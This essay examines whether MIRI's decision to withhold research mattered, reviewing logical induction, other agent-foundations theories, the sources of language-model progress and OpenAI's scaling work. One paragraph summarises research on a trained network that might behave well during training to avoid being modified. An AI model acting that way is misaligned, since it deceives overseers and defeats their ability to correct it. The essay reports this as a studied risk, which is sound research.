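The reasoner can even hold sensible beliefs about its own beliefs, which is difficult because of statements like "the price of this statement is below 50 cents today". If the price is below 50 cents, the statement is true and traders should buy. Otherwise it is false and they should sell. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this paradox by requiring each trader's orders to change continuously with prices. A trader who buys at one price and sells at a higher one must then do nothing at some price in between, and the market can settle there.

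### Why it is too slow to run

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that logical inductors exist by describing an algorithm for one. It simulates the whole economy, and each day it does roughly the following:

1. It takes the first n traders from a list of all efficiently computable traders.
2. It makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scales back any copy that might overspend.
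3. It merges the copies into one large trader, giving trader number k with budget b a weight of 2^(−k−b). If any trader on the list could exploit the market, the merged trader could too.
4. It searches for prices at which the merged trader gains at most 2^(−n) dollars, whatever turns out to be true.

Since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … adds up to 1, the merged trader can never make more than a dollar in total, so no trader on the list exploits the market. A theorem from topology guarantees that suitable prices exist, but the algorithm finds them by trying one set after another.

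Suppose the merged trader deals in only 50 statements. Even with prices in whole cents, there are about 10^100 possible price lists (101^50), and the algorithm has to check each one against up to a million billion (2^50) combinations of true and false. A better search would help, but most programs on a list of all possible traders are useless, so the market might run for a very long time before a useful one joined.

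For any logical inductor, no program can calculate how long each theorem's price will take to get close to $1 and stay there. Such a program could be used to decide whether any given statement has a proof, and logicians proved in the 1930s that no program can do that.

Garrabrant and colleagues wrote that logical inductors are "not intended for practical use" and have "abysmal runtime". They compared their result to Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction. Solomonoff's ideal predictor considers every computable hypothesis and favours the simpler ones, and no computer can run it exactly. But its basic approach of consulting many predictors, rewarding accuracy and penalising complexity is common in machine learning, where programs that combine predictors are called ensemble methods.

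Garrabrant and colleagues hoped that logical induction would lead to useful algorithms, and MIRI's post announcing the result, *New paper* (2016), repeated the hope in a footnote. These algorithms would add experts who make no predictions of their own but bet against inconsistencies in the combined forecast. Although MIRI had checked the paper for danger, it openly pointed to the most likely way for the idea to become useful in engineering.

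### Five other public theories

In functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares set out in 2017, an agent chooses the output of the function that determines its action. Suppose two copies of one program must each cooperate with or betray the other, and each does better by betraying, whatever the other does. By standard reasoning, each should betray. But the copies will act alike because they run the same code. Under functional decision theory, each therefore chooses the best output for the function they both compute, which is to cooperate. To make this choice, the agent has to consider what would follow if its code produced an output that it does not produce. Such an output is logically impossible, and Garrabrant and colleagues listed questions of this kind among the problems that logical induction leaves open.

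In 2018, Abram Demski and Garrabrant published a survey of embedded agency, the general problem of an agent that is part of its world. The survey organises a set of problems, including how to keep the parts of an agent from working against each other, but doesn't offer an algorithm.

Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, from 2020, describe where an agent ends and its environment begins. A frame consists of a set A of things the agent might do, a set E of ways the environment might be, and a function that gives the resulting world for each pair. For example, if a householder can lock the door or not, and a burglar may come or not, the householder can prevent a burglary by locking the door but can't stop the burglar from coming. Drawing the boundary elsewhere gives a different frame for the same world. Researchers can use the mathematics to compare such frames and ask what each agent controls.

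Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, deals with a reasoner that is too small to contain an accurate model of its world. An ordinary Bayesian spreads belief over a list of hypotheses and usually needs the truth to be on the list. An infra-Bayesian can use a whole set of probability distributions and choose the action with the best worst case:

choose a to maximise min over μ in M of E_μ[U(a)],

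where M is the set of distributions and U is the payoff. If one action pays $10 with a probability somewhere between 30% and 80%, its worst expected payoff is $3, so the agent prefers a certain $4. This is a theory of learning, and of the five it looks the most likely to lead to an algorithm.

*Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and four others, is the closest of these results to deep learning. It considers whether training could produce a network that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal, and whether that goal could differ from the one the engineers trained for. Such a network might behave well during training to avoid being modified. The paper develops the worry about evolution and birth control that Soares raised in 2018. It describes a risk but gives engineers no technique for building a stronger model.

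### Who has used the theories

In 2018, Soares said that machine-learning researchers were using neither logical induction nor functional decision theory, and that neither was supposed to have practical relevance for them. He had an interest in saying so, since he was explaining why MIRI would lose little by publishing less. But the later work that is easiest to find on logical induction and closely related problems supports him, since it consists of theory and proposals.

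*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) restates the original result in shorter form. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) addresses the related problem of extending ordinary prediction markets to statements of formal logic, including some that nobody could ever conclusively verify or falsify. Neither paper includes a method for training a model.

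The nearest thing to an engineering use is a proposal by Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025), *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, for a learning system made of many small programs that bid for the right to act. The winner pays its bid to the previous winner, acts, collects any reward, and then receives the next winner's bid. A program therefore does well if it leaves things in a state that others will pay for. The paper shows that such a market can reproduce the calculations of a simple neural network, and suggests using markets to build reasoning models. But it appeared in a conference track for "blue sky" ideas, and Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh wrote that it remained to be seen how standard problems would fit the more ambitious version of their design.

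Logical induction is cited as related work on markets and limited reasoners, but market-based learning comes mainly from older work. John Holland's "bucket brigade" had rules bidding against each other, and Jürgen Schmidhuber and Eric Baum developed the approach long before MIRI worked on it. If market-based learning became important, logical induction would deserve only a small part of the credit.

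Checking every paper that cites logical induction might still turn up an exception. There is much less evidence about the other theories. Soares's remark covers functional decision theory only up to 2018, and it can't cover Cartesian frames, infra-Bayesianism or *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which appeared later. Judging by their content, these theories are unlikely to have sped up language models, but that judgement isn't based on evidence about who used them.

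### Arbitrage and language-model forecasts

Some recent work on forecasting looks a lot like logical induction put into practice. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tries to judge forecasts about distant events before they happen. It asks language models logically related questions and measures how much an arbitrageur could make from the answers.

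Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that an event will happen and also a 60% chance that it won't. In the artificial market used for scoring, a trader who moves the price of a true statement from p to p′ earns ln(p′/p) dollars. Moving both prices to 50% therefore earns ln(0.5/0.6) + ln(0.5/0.4), or about 4 cents, whether or not the event happens. This guaranteed profit grows as the forecasts become more inconsistent.

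The resemblance to a trader in a logical inductor is obvious, but Paleka and colleagues did not cite the logical induction paper. They cited Robin Hanson's work on market scoring and the philosophical literature on Dutch books, sets of bets that guarantee somebody a loss. Garrabrant and colleagues also started from Dutch-book arguments. Logical induction may have had an indirect influence, since Pallavi Sudhir devised the forecasting method described below and cited logical induction the following year.

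More consistent models tended to be more accurate. Across the models tested, the overall correlation between inconsistency and forecasting error ranged from 0.49 to 0.85, depending on the measure and the set of questions. This may be partly because more capable models are better at both consistency and forecasting.

Paleka and colleagues then tried to make a forecaster more accurate by making it more consistent. Their program, ArbitrageForecaster, asked the language model GPT-4o mini related questions, calculated the consistent probabilities that an arbitrageur would move its answers to, and returned those instead. The forecasts became more consistent on the kinds of check that the program used, but not reliably more consistent on other checks or reliably more accurate. This makes sense because a forecaster can pass several of the checks by answering 50% to every question, whatever the evidence.

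Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) had earlier found something similar in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. They prompted GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite. The rate of serious contradictions between the two fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but the rate between different wordings of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

These experiments were cheap and used models that are now old, and Paleka and colleagues did not train a model for consistency. They suggested doing so in future work, subject to weighing the benefits and drawbacks for safety. Training on outcomes is more direct and does not require a market of traders. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) rewarded language models for the accuracy of their forecasts of real events, using five scoring rules that all encourage honest probabilities.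 The choice of rule affected the models' calibration and the kinds of errors they made.

Arbitrage between related beliefs was a good candidate for a part of MIRI's theory that could help with practical forecasting. So far, its clearest use has been in evaluating forecasters.

### Did MIRI publish only the safe ideas?

The published results are a biased control group, because MIRI tried to check its ideas for danger before releasing them, and ideas that pass such a check may well be less dangerous than those that fail it. Anna Salamon recalled that MIRI took such precautions with logical induction. She called timeless decision theory, the forerunner of functional decision theory, an even more extreme example.

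The strength of this objection depends on how well the check worked. If the consequences of an insight are as hard to foresee as Soares argued, MIRI could not have filtered out many dangerous ideas, and the published theories are a reasonable sample. If the check did work, MIRI could have kept checking results and publishing the ones that passed, at least as far as the risk of advancing capabilities was concerned. The objection is strongest if MIRI could recognise obviously dangerous ideas but not subtle ones. Even then, logical induction comes from a time when MIRI still published most of its theoretical work, so the selection was probably milder than it later became.

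Kosoy's practice suggests that researchers rule out some work before there is anything to publish. MIRI funded her research, but she said that the 2018 policy had no direct effect on her and that she had always used her own judgement about what to release. She made the vast majority of her work public. She didn't pursue research that she thought would increase risk on balance, and the ideas she kept private were mostly early and undeveloped.

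This answers part of the objection, since by her account there is no large store of unpublished dangerous results. It also moves the bias to the choice of what to research, because nobody can observe what she would have found in the directions she avoided. Soares wanted to spare researchers this sort of restraint, which he thought might cut them off from most of the deep ideas they were looking for. But Kosoy helped develop a substantial theory, infra-Bayesianism, in the open, so restraint does not always prevent ambitious work. If she can judge the risk of a research direction in advance, her practice also avoids the problem of keeping a secret.

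The sample's small size is a more serious weakness than its bias. Suppose each published theory has the same independent chance r of contributing to a capabilities method. The chance that none of six contributes is (1 − r)^6, which stays above 5% until r reaches about 39%. Even if all six theories had demonstrably gone unused, that would rule out only a very high risk. The illustrative odds in the first section, 5% times 30%, give an r of 1.5%, and six papers are too few to distinguish that from 3% or from zero. The content of the theories is better evidence, because nobody can run a logical inductor and a survey of open problems contains no method for training a network.

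### How long an idea takes to become useful

Deep ideas can also go unused for decades. Solomonoff published his theory of induction in 1964, and *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) drew a practical method from it. The paper argues that training a language model approximates Solomonoff's ideal predictor. From this it derives the rule that prompts should favor worked examples where the model is least confident of the right answer. On text-classification tests, this worked better than choosing the examples where the model was most confident, especially with smaller models.

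Ten years would have been too soon to declare Solomonoff's theory useless. But engineers had built large language models before this paper explained them in his terms, and machine-learning researchers had been picking out examples that a model is unsure about since the 1990s. The link to ensemble methods is also looser than MIRI's announcement suggested, since boosting, one of the best known, came from a separate branch of learning theory. In both cases other people reached similar methods without relying on the theory, so it probably did little to speed up their development.

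Logical induction has been public for ten years, the longer of the two periods Soares mentioned when he wrote that it is hard to foresee what an insight will lead to. He didn't mean this as a deadline, and an old theory can suddenly become practical when a missing component arrives. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh think language models may be such a component for market-based learning, which neural networks had displaced. Their proposal is the best reason to keep following logical induction. But logical induction would confirm MIRI's fear only if somebody made the markets work, found that this required something from the 2016 paper that Holland's tradition did not already provide, and did both soon enough to affect when AGI arrives.

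## Which ideas made language models better

A search for people who used MIRI's theories can miss influence that left no citation. Another approach is to trace the ideas behind the AI systems that succeeded, starting with language models, the neural networks trained to predict text.

In October 2018, a month before MIRI's announcement, Google released BERT, a model that got the top scores on reading tests but couldn't write a coherent paragraph. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had scored 42 out of 42 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) describes how the dominant methods changed between these two models. Engineers first adjusted a model separately for each task, then gave one large model a few examples in its prompt, then trained models on instructions and human feedback, and most recently trained them to reason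 at length and use tools.

Meanwhile, the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, and datasets about 2.5-fold, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). To separate the effect of ideas from that of hardware, researchers need to measure both in the same unit.

### Measuring ideas in units of computation

Researchers usually measure an improvement by its compute-equivalent gain. If an old method needs C arithmetic operations to reach a certain score, a new method with a gain of f(C) needs only C / f(C). The gain is written as a function of C because it can vary with the compute budget, and for the most important ideas it varies a great deal.

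Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated the total gain from improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. They took 231 models published between 2012 and 2023 and started from the equation

L = A / N^α + B / D^β,

where L is the prediction error, N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. They then let each parameter and each word of text count for more in later years. The rate of increase that best fitted the data was their measure of algorithmic progress.

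By this measure, the computation needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. At that rate, efficiency improved about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023, while the computation developers used grew about a million-fold. The added computation therefore accounts for just under 60% of the combined growth on a log scale (six powers of ten, compared with a little over four for efficiency). Later authors often quote the 22,000 for 2012 to 2023, alongside a ten-million-fold increase in computation. In a separate calculation, Ho and colleagues attributed 60–95% of the improvement in performance to scale and the rest to algorithms.

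Their method can't identify any particular idea because it uses the publication date as a stand-in for everything that improved over time, including the quality of the training text. The 22,000 is also an extrapolation, larger than any gain Ho and colleagues found in their data. Ho later wrote in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the paper had wrongly treated all laboratories as equally good at any given time, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower.

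### Two ideas account for most of the gain

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to identify the ideas behind the 22,000-fold gain. They began with ablation experiments, in which a researcher changes one component of a model, retrains it and measures the difference. They tested the optimizer (the rule for adjusting parameters), normalization (which keeps the network's internal numbers in a workable range) and several smaller components. Most of these changes produced less than a twofold gain.

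Combining all the changes, including the switch from the older LSTM design to a small Transformer, gave only a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlap. Gundlach and colleagues then added published estimates for three things they hadn't tested: networks that run only some of their parts at a time (2-fold), better data (3-fold) and better ways of cutting text into pieces (1.6-fold). The total is 7.9 × 2 × 3 × 1.6, or about 76, which is still 290 times too small.

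Their explanation is that the gain from the Transformer depends on scale. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes text one piece at a time and carries forward a compressed memory of the earlier pieces. A Transformer instead compares each piece directly with every earlier one and gives more weight to the relevant ones, an operation called attention. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes and found that the error followed a power law:

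L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α),

where 1.9 is an estimate of the error that no model can remove. The exponent α was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer. Setting the two errors equal shows that the Transformer's gain grows in proportion to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28. Every tenfold increase in the LSTM's budget therefore nearly doubles the Transformer's advantage. In the experiments, this advantage rose from about 8-fold at a high error to 29-fold at a lower one. Extrapolated to a typical large budget of 2023, it reaches 352-fold.

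Small refinements to the Transformer after 2017 hardly changed the exponent. The only other idea that became more valuable with scale was a correction to the balance between model size and data. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI, some of them motivated by safety, published a rule for dividing a training budget between the two. DeepMind researchers showed in 2022 that the rule produced models that were too large and trained on too little text. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that the correction made training 3.7 times as efficient at 2023 budgets, assuming that developers had been following the old rule.

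The two ideas together are worth 352 × 3.7, or about 1,300. All the other innovations contribute about 2.6, for a total of roughly 3,360. Since gains multiply, their shares are easiest to compare on a log scale:

log(1,300) / log(3,360) ≈ 3.11 / 3.53 ≈ 88%.

The Transformer alone accounts for 72%. The reconstruction still falls short of Ho's estimate by a factor of 6.5. This gap might come from better data, many small innovations, or errors in either calculation.

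The total of 3,360 is very uncertain. The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, whereas GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion. The extrapolation covers a more than 10,000-fold increase in computation, and Epoch AI described a similar one in an earlier version of the paper as heroic. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total could be as low as 485 or as high as 35,860, even with the measured results at the low end held fixed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) quotes a total of 6,930, apparently from the earlier version. LSTMs might also scale better if engineers had spent as many years tuning large ones as they have spent on Transformers. The finding that two ideas account for most of the gain is more reliable than the estimate of its size, because it held in all the tests that varied the exponents.

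### What a single idea can be worth

The Transformer is good evidence that ideas matter. Ho and colleagues estimated its gain directly at about sevenfold, with an interval from 3 to 46. If the computation in training runs doubles every six months, as they assumed, a sevenfold gain saved about 17 months of waiting for larger runs. The 352-fold gain would have saved more than four years. Both figures hold only if nobody would have found a substitute, which is unlikely, because translation researchers had been using attention since 2014 and many of them wanted faster training.

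People who say that AI progress came from scale and not from ideas are therefore overstating the case against secrecy. Scaling worked as well as it did partly because of the Transformer, an idea that Google published for anyone to use. The history also supports Soares's view that it is hard to judge an idea early. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an innovation of this kind can look modest in small experiments, and that some might even make small models worse. A cautious researcher who tested the Transformer on a small budget would have seen a useful improvement but could easily have missed how much it would matter later.

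MIRI, however, withheld a different kind of idea. The Transformer is a design for a network, and the DeepMind correction is a rule for allocating training compute. Neither required anyone to understand what an agent is or what it means to have a goal.

### Where the ideas came from

The table lists the main innovations in pretraining, with the gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured or took from other research.

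| Innovation | Origin | Problem it addressed | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Google and the University of Toronto, 2017 | Translating text without processing words one at a time, so that chips could do more of the training in parallel | 352 at 2023 budgets |
| Rebalancing model size and data | DeepMind, 2022 | Getting the best model from a fixed budget | 3.7 at 2023 budgets |
| Mixture of experts, in which only part of the network runs for each piece of text | MIT and the University of Toronto, 1991; Google, 2017 | Adding parameters without a matching increase in computation | about 2 |
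| Adam optimizer | University of Amsterdam and University of Toronto, 2014 | Choosing step sizes when the error signal is noisy | under 2 |
| Layer normalization and a cheaper variant | University of Toronto, 2016; Edinburgh and Zurich, 2019 | Making training faster and more stable | under 2 |
| Rotary position encoding | Zhuiyi Technology, Shenzhen, 2021 | Representing the distance between words | small |
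| SwiGLU activation | Google, 2020 | Finding a better version of one layer in the Transformer | small |
| FlashAttention | Stanford, 2022 | Moving less data in and out of a chip's memory | saves time, not operations |

These are problems of translation, numerical stability and hardware. Some of the solutions had very little theory behind them. Noam Shazeer, who introduced SwiGLU, offered no explanation for its success and attributed it to "divine benevolence". One of the inventors may have taken something from MIRI's papers, and such informal influence would be hard to detect. But nobody needed a theory of agency to state these problems, and engineers could recognise a solution by checking whether the error went down or the training ran faster.

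Better training data also improved language models, although it has no single inventor. In 2019, a typical public dataset consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. By 2025, developers were collecting pages from the whole web and training a separate program to predict which of them would improve a model.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared improvements in data and model design by training models on many combinations of public recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. On a collection of ten fairly easy tests, switching from the oldest data to the newest helped as much as using 12 times the computation, while switching from the oldest model design to the newest helped only as much as using 3.7 times. This is consistent with the Transformer's large share of progress in the longer history, because the 2019 recipe already used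 a Transformer.

Patel and Han used small budgets, and they think careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from poorer text. They also argue that model research contributed mainly by making larger training runs possible. As networks grow, training can become unstable or run out of memory, and many of the design changes fixed these problems. Measuring efficiency in small models misses nearly all of the benefit of those changes.

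Much of this work is trial and error. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, observed that many past improvements in data look like ones an automated researcher could find by training on different datasets and comparing the results. Soares similarly wrote in 2018 that people might hill-climb their way to AGI.

### Reinforcement learning as a theory of agency

Since 2023, a growing share of the progress has come from methods applied after pretraining. In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, a model attempts a math or programming problem many times, a program checks each result, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Models trained this way write out long chains of reasoning, so they use more computation on each answer. The technique grew largely out of efforts to make language models solve multi-step math problems.

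Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that switching from conventional to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining computation would have. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so for 18 months its gains came entirely from work after pretraining, including much more computation for reinforcement learning.

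Reinforcement learning began as a theory of agents. An agent observes the state of its environment, chooses an action, receives a reward, and learns to choose actions that bring more reward over time. The mathematics goes back to Richard Bellman's work on sequential decisions in the 1950s, and Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto helped turn it into a branch of machine learning in the 1980s. It succeeded in games long before it became central to language models, which first had to be good enough to solve some of the problems and earn a reward. So a theory of agency can become very important decades after it is developed, which is roughly what Soares feared.

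But this theory was in the textbooks well before 2018, so MIRI could not have withheld it. MIRI worked on questions that the standard theory leaves out, such as how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself. Engineers can train a reasoning model without answering those questions. In that training, the environment is a mathematics problem, the action is a piece of text, and the reward is 1 if the checking program accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't.

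### Evidence from 2026

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It estimated how much of each model's score on a broad test came from computation, from techniques shared across the field, and from techniques particular to one company. For the best models, computation explained 80–90% of performance. Computation grew about 5,000-fold over the period, while shared techniques were worth only a 7.5-fold increase in computation. Ideas mattered more for smaller models, where one company used computation about 61 times as efficiently as small developers did. Mertens and colleagues suggest that such advantages come from things like fine-tuning, better datasets and good engineering, but they can't identify the techniques from their statistics.

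Google DeepMind has given two accounts of its progress that are hard to reconcile, but neither includes a new theory of how agents reason as a cause. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI was automating parts of the work. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that the laboratory attributed the model's above-trend score to more computation and organisational investment. In late November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, instead called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

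METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied the same question at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's conclusion that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the acceleration probably came from AI doing AI research. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it might "accelerate other AI developers".

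Anthropic, a leading laboratory, was therefore withholding research partly for a reason that MIRI had given in 2018, though it also has competitors to worry about. If a laboratory had adopted an idea from agent foundations in the past few years, such secrecy might have kept that out of the public record. But the methods that improved language models from BERT to the first reasoning models are mostly public, and their inventors were working on translation, training budgets, unstable networks and mathematics problems.

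## Safety-minded researchers and the discovery that scale works

People worried about AI risk have made language models more capable, though not through theories of agency. In 2019 and 2020, a group at OpenAI showed that language models improve predictably as they grow, published the finding, and trained a model more than a hundred times the size of its predecessor. Several leading members of the group cared about safety and later founded Anthropic.

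### Building GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI committed itself to both capabilities and caution in its charter of April 2018. It wrote that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not give it enough influence over AGI. It was publishing most of its research at the time, but it expected to publish less in the future and expected sharing work on safety, policy and standards to become more important.

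In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a Transformer with 1.5 billion parameters. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) described it as a direct scale-up of an earlier model, with more than ten times the parameters and data. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 only to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, but it could write several coherent paragraphs, and translate and summarise a little. OpenAI guessed that more computation and data would improve it.

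A scaling law makes that guess precise. It is an equation, fitted to experiments, that predicts a model's error from its size, its data or the computation used to train it. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and found that, given enough text and training,

L(N) = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076,

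where N is the number of parameters and L is the average error in predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. Doubling N multiplies the error by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95. A 5% improvement for twice the size looks like a poor bargain, but the gains compound. The formula gives an error of 2.30 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 1.60 for one with 175 billion. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, so this probability rises from about 10% (e^−2.30) to about 20% (e^−1.60), taking a geometric average.

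Kaplan and colleagues found similar laws for data and computation, and found that the exact proportions of the network hardly mattered. A laboratory could therefore train small models to estimate how well a large one would do before paying for it. They advised laboratories with ten times the computation to make the model about five times larger and use only twice the data, a balance that DeepMind later corrected. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) credits the original advice with leading to very large models such as GPT-3.

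The law still did not guarantee further progress. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that their equations would contradict each other at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days of computation, so the trend had to fail by then. (A petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for one day.) They thought this figure could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, and training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. Kaplan and colleagues also did not know whether a lower error would make a model better at useful tasks.

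The GPT-3 results resolved much of that second question in May 2020. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained eight models, the largest with 175 billion parameters, and tested whether the models could pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, with no further training. The largest model answered 64.3% of questions on a trivia test without examples and 71.2% with them. With examples, it matched or beat the best models trained specially for the test under the same conditions. Larger models also tended to benefit more from examples.

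### Who did the work, and why

At least seven of the people involved later helped found Anthropic.

| Work | Later founders of Anthropic | Their part |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 announcement, 2019 | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark | Three of the seven authors |
| Scaling-law paper, 2020 | Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown, Dario Amodei | Kaplan and McCandlish led the research, Brown worked on the Transformer code and Amodei gave guidance |
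| GPT-3, 2020 | Dario Amodei, Tom Brown, Ben Mann, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Jack Clark | Amodei designed and led the research, Brown and Mann helped build and train the models, Kaplan and McCandlish predicted the gains, and Clark led the analysis of ethical impacts |

In a conversation that Anthropic released in December 2024, its founders gave two safety reasons for their work on scaling. One was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people prefer. Dario Amodei called this "the whole reason for scaling these models up", because smaller models weren't clever enough for it to work. The founders also hoped that a system trained on human language would pick up the implicit knowledge needed to understand human values. The other reason was forecasting. Amodei's safety team at OpenAI did the scaling research partly because its members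 thought good predictions about AI would make people take the team and the safety problem more seriously.

Some people at OpenAI also worried about what they called hardware overhang. If researchers held back while chips kept improving, somebody might later scale up suddenly, leaving society less time to adjust. On this view, faster progress in 2020 could make the later, more dangerous stages slower. Paul Christiano, who worked on safety there, still thought in hindsight that the effect was real and large. However, anyone who wants to build AI quickly for other reasons can make the same argument, and it leaves out the extra chips that manufacturers make when demand rises.

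The founders were describing their motives several years later, and their company depends on scaling, but there is earlier evidence that their concern was real. Amodei and Chris Olah, another founder, helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* at Google in 2016, and in 2019 Amodei told a journalist that he wanted a language model strong enough for a meaningful conversation about human values. He also believed in scale itself. He told Fortune (2023) that his group had been among the first to think that more computation would keep improving models almost without end, and that models would also need alignment because computation alone would not give them values.

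Other contributors had other reasons. Kaplan said he had grown bored with physics and wanted to spend more time with his friends. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had been an early advocate of scaling this kind of model. Not everyone concerned about safety agreed with the company's direction. Achiam (2023), an OpenAI researcher, recalled that in 2019 he opposed any future commercialisation because he feared what the incentives would do to the company.

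MIRI's kind of research once seemed the natural way into AI safety. One founder who wanted to help with safety in 2016 remembered hearing that this required being "super good at decision theory", and joined OpenAI as an engineer instead. The engineers who made that choice had far more influence on what AI could do than the people who did MIRI's kind of research.

### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI applied the charter's expectation about publishing to GPT-2. It released a technical paper and a much smaller model, but withheld the full model, training data and training code. It quoted the charter and called the decision an experiment. OpenAI feared that people would use the model for fake news, impersonation and spam, not that a rival would build AGI sooner. It knew that some researchers could reproduce the work, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and gain time for discussion.

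OpenAI then released the GPT-2 models in order of size: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. The largest stayed private for nine months, but outsiders rebuilt it in about six. According to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, two graduate students at Brown University with no background in language modelling replicated it in August, and OpenAI knew of five other groups that had done the same. By November, other developers had released larger models.

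Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) concluded in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that "security through obscurity" would no longer work, because OpenAI had already described GPT-2 and released smaller versions. They found little sign of misuse, though they could not see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* also reported no strong evidence of misuse, so it is hard to say whether delaying the full model prevented any harm.

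But restraint spread to some other developers. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich who had replicated the model, decided not to publish his version after talking to other researchers. Some other groups released their versions in stages, as did the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington with a similar model. The Brown students published theirs, partly to show that they could, and that was enough to end the secrecy for everybody.

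This was a weak test of MIRI's policy, because OpenAI withheld a finished product but published the general method and announced how well it worked. Outsiders had much less to copy from MIRI, which kept its methods secret and sometimes even the existence of a project. They also had no strong reason to look for results that MIRI hadn't advertised.

With GPT-3, OpenAI again published a paper but withheld the model. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* found that 23 months passed before Meta completed an explicit replication and released an equally good model. DeepMind had trained a better model, Gopher, after only seven months. The cost of training probably delayed small groups more than OpenAI's publication choices did. That cost was much less of an obstacle for rich laboratories, the readers most able to turn an insight into AGI.

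### Was scale the secret that mattered?

By MIRI's reasoning, the discovery that scale works was the period's strongest candidate for secrecy. It came partly from people trying to make AI safe, and it was clearly useful to anyone with enough computers who wanted to build more capable AI. The value of keeping it secret therefore depends on how soon others would have found it and acted on it.

Much of the OpenAI scaling result was already public. At the Chinese company Baidu, Hestness, Narang and colleagues had used roughly 50 years of processor time to find power laws in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition (*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, 2017). They cited an earlier speech-recognition paper led by Amodei, who had also worked at Baidu, and argued for continued growth in computation. Four months before the OpenAI paper, *A Constructive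 Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) gave a way to predict error from the size of both the model and the dataset. Companies were also acting on the idea. Before GPT-3 appeared, Nvidia had trained a language model with 8 billion parameters, Google one with 11 billion and Microsoft one with 17 billion. Keeping the OpenAI formula private would probably have gained a few months at most.

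Many researchers suspected that larger models would be better, but few laboratories were willing to spend heavily to find out how much better. GPT-3 was ten times the size of any earlier model of its type, and its results showed rivals that such an investment could succeed. Even then, senior managers at Google and Meta declined to commit comparable resources until ChatGPT changed their minds more than two years later. That hesitation suggests that they would have waited even longer without GPT-3, and that OpenAI's decision to build and reveal it brought the later race forward, though it is unclear by how much. DeepMind's seven-month lag could mean that it copied GPT-3 quickly or that it was already heading in the same direction.

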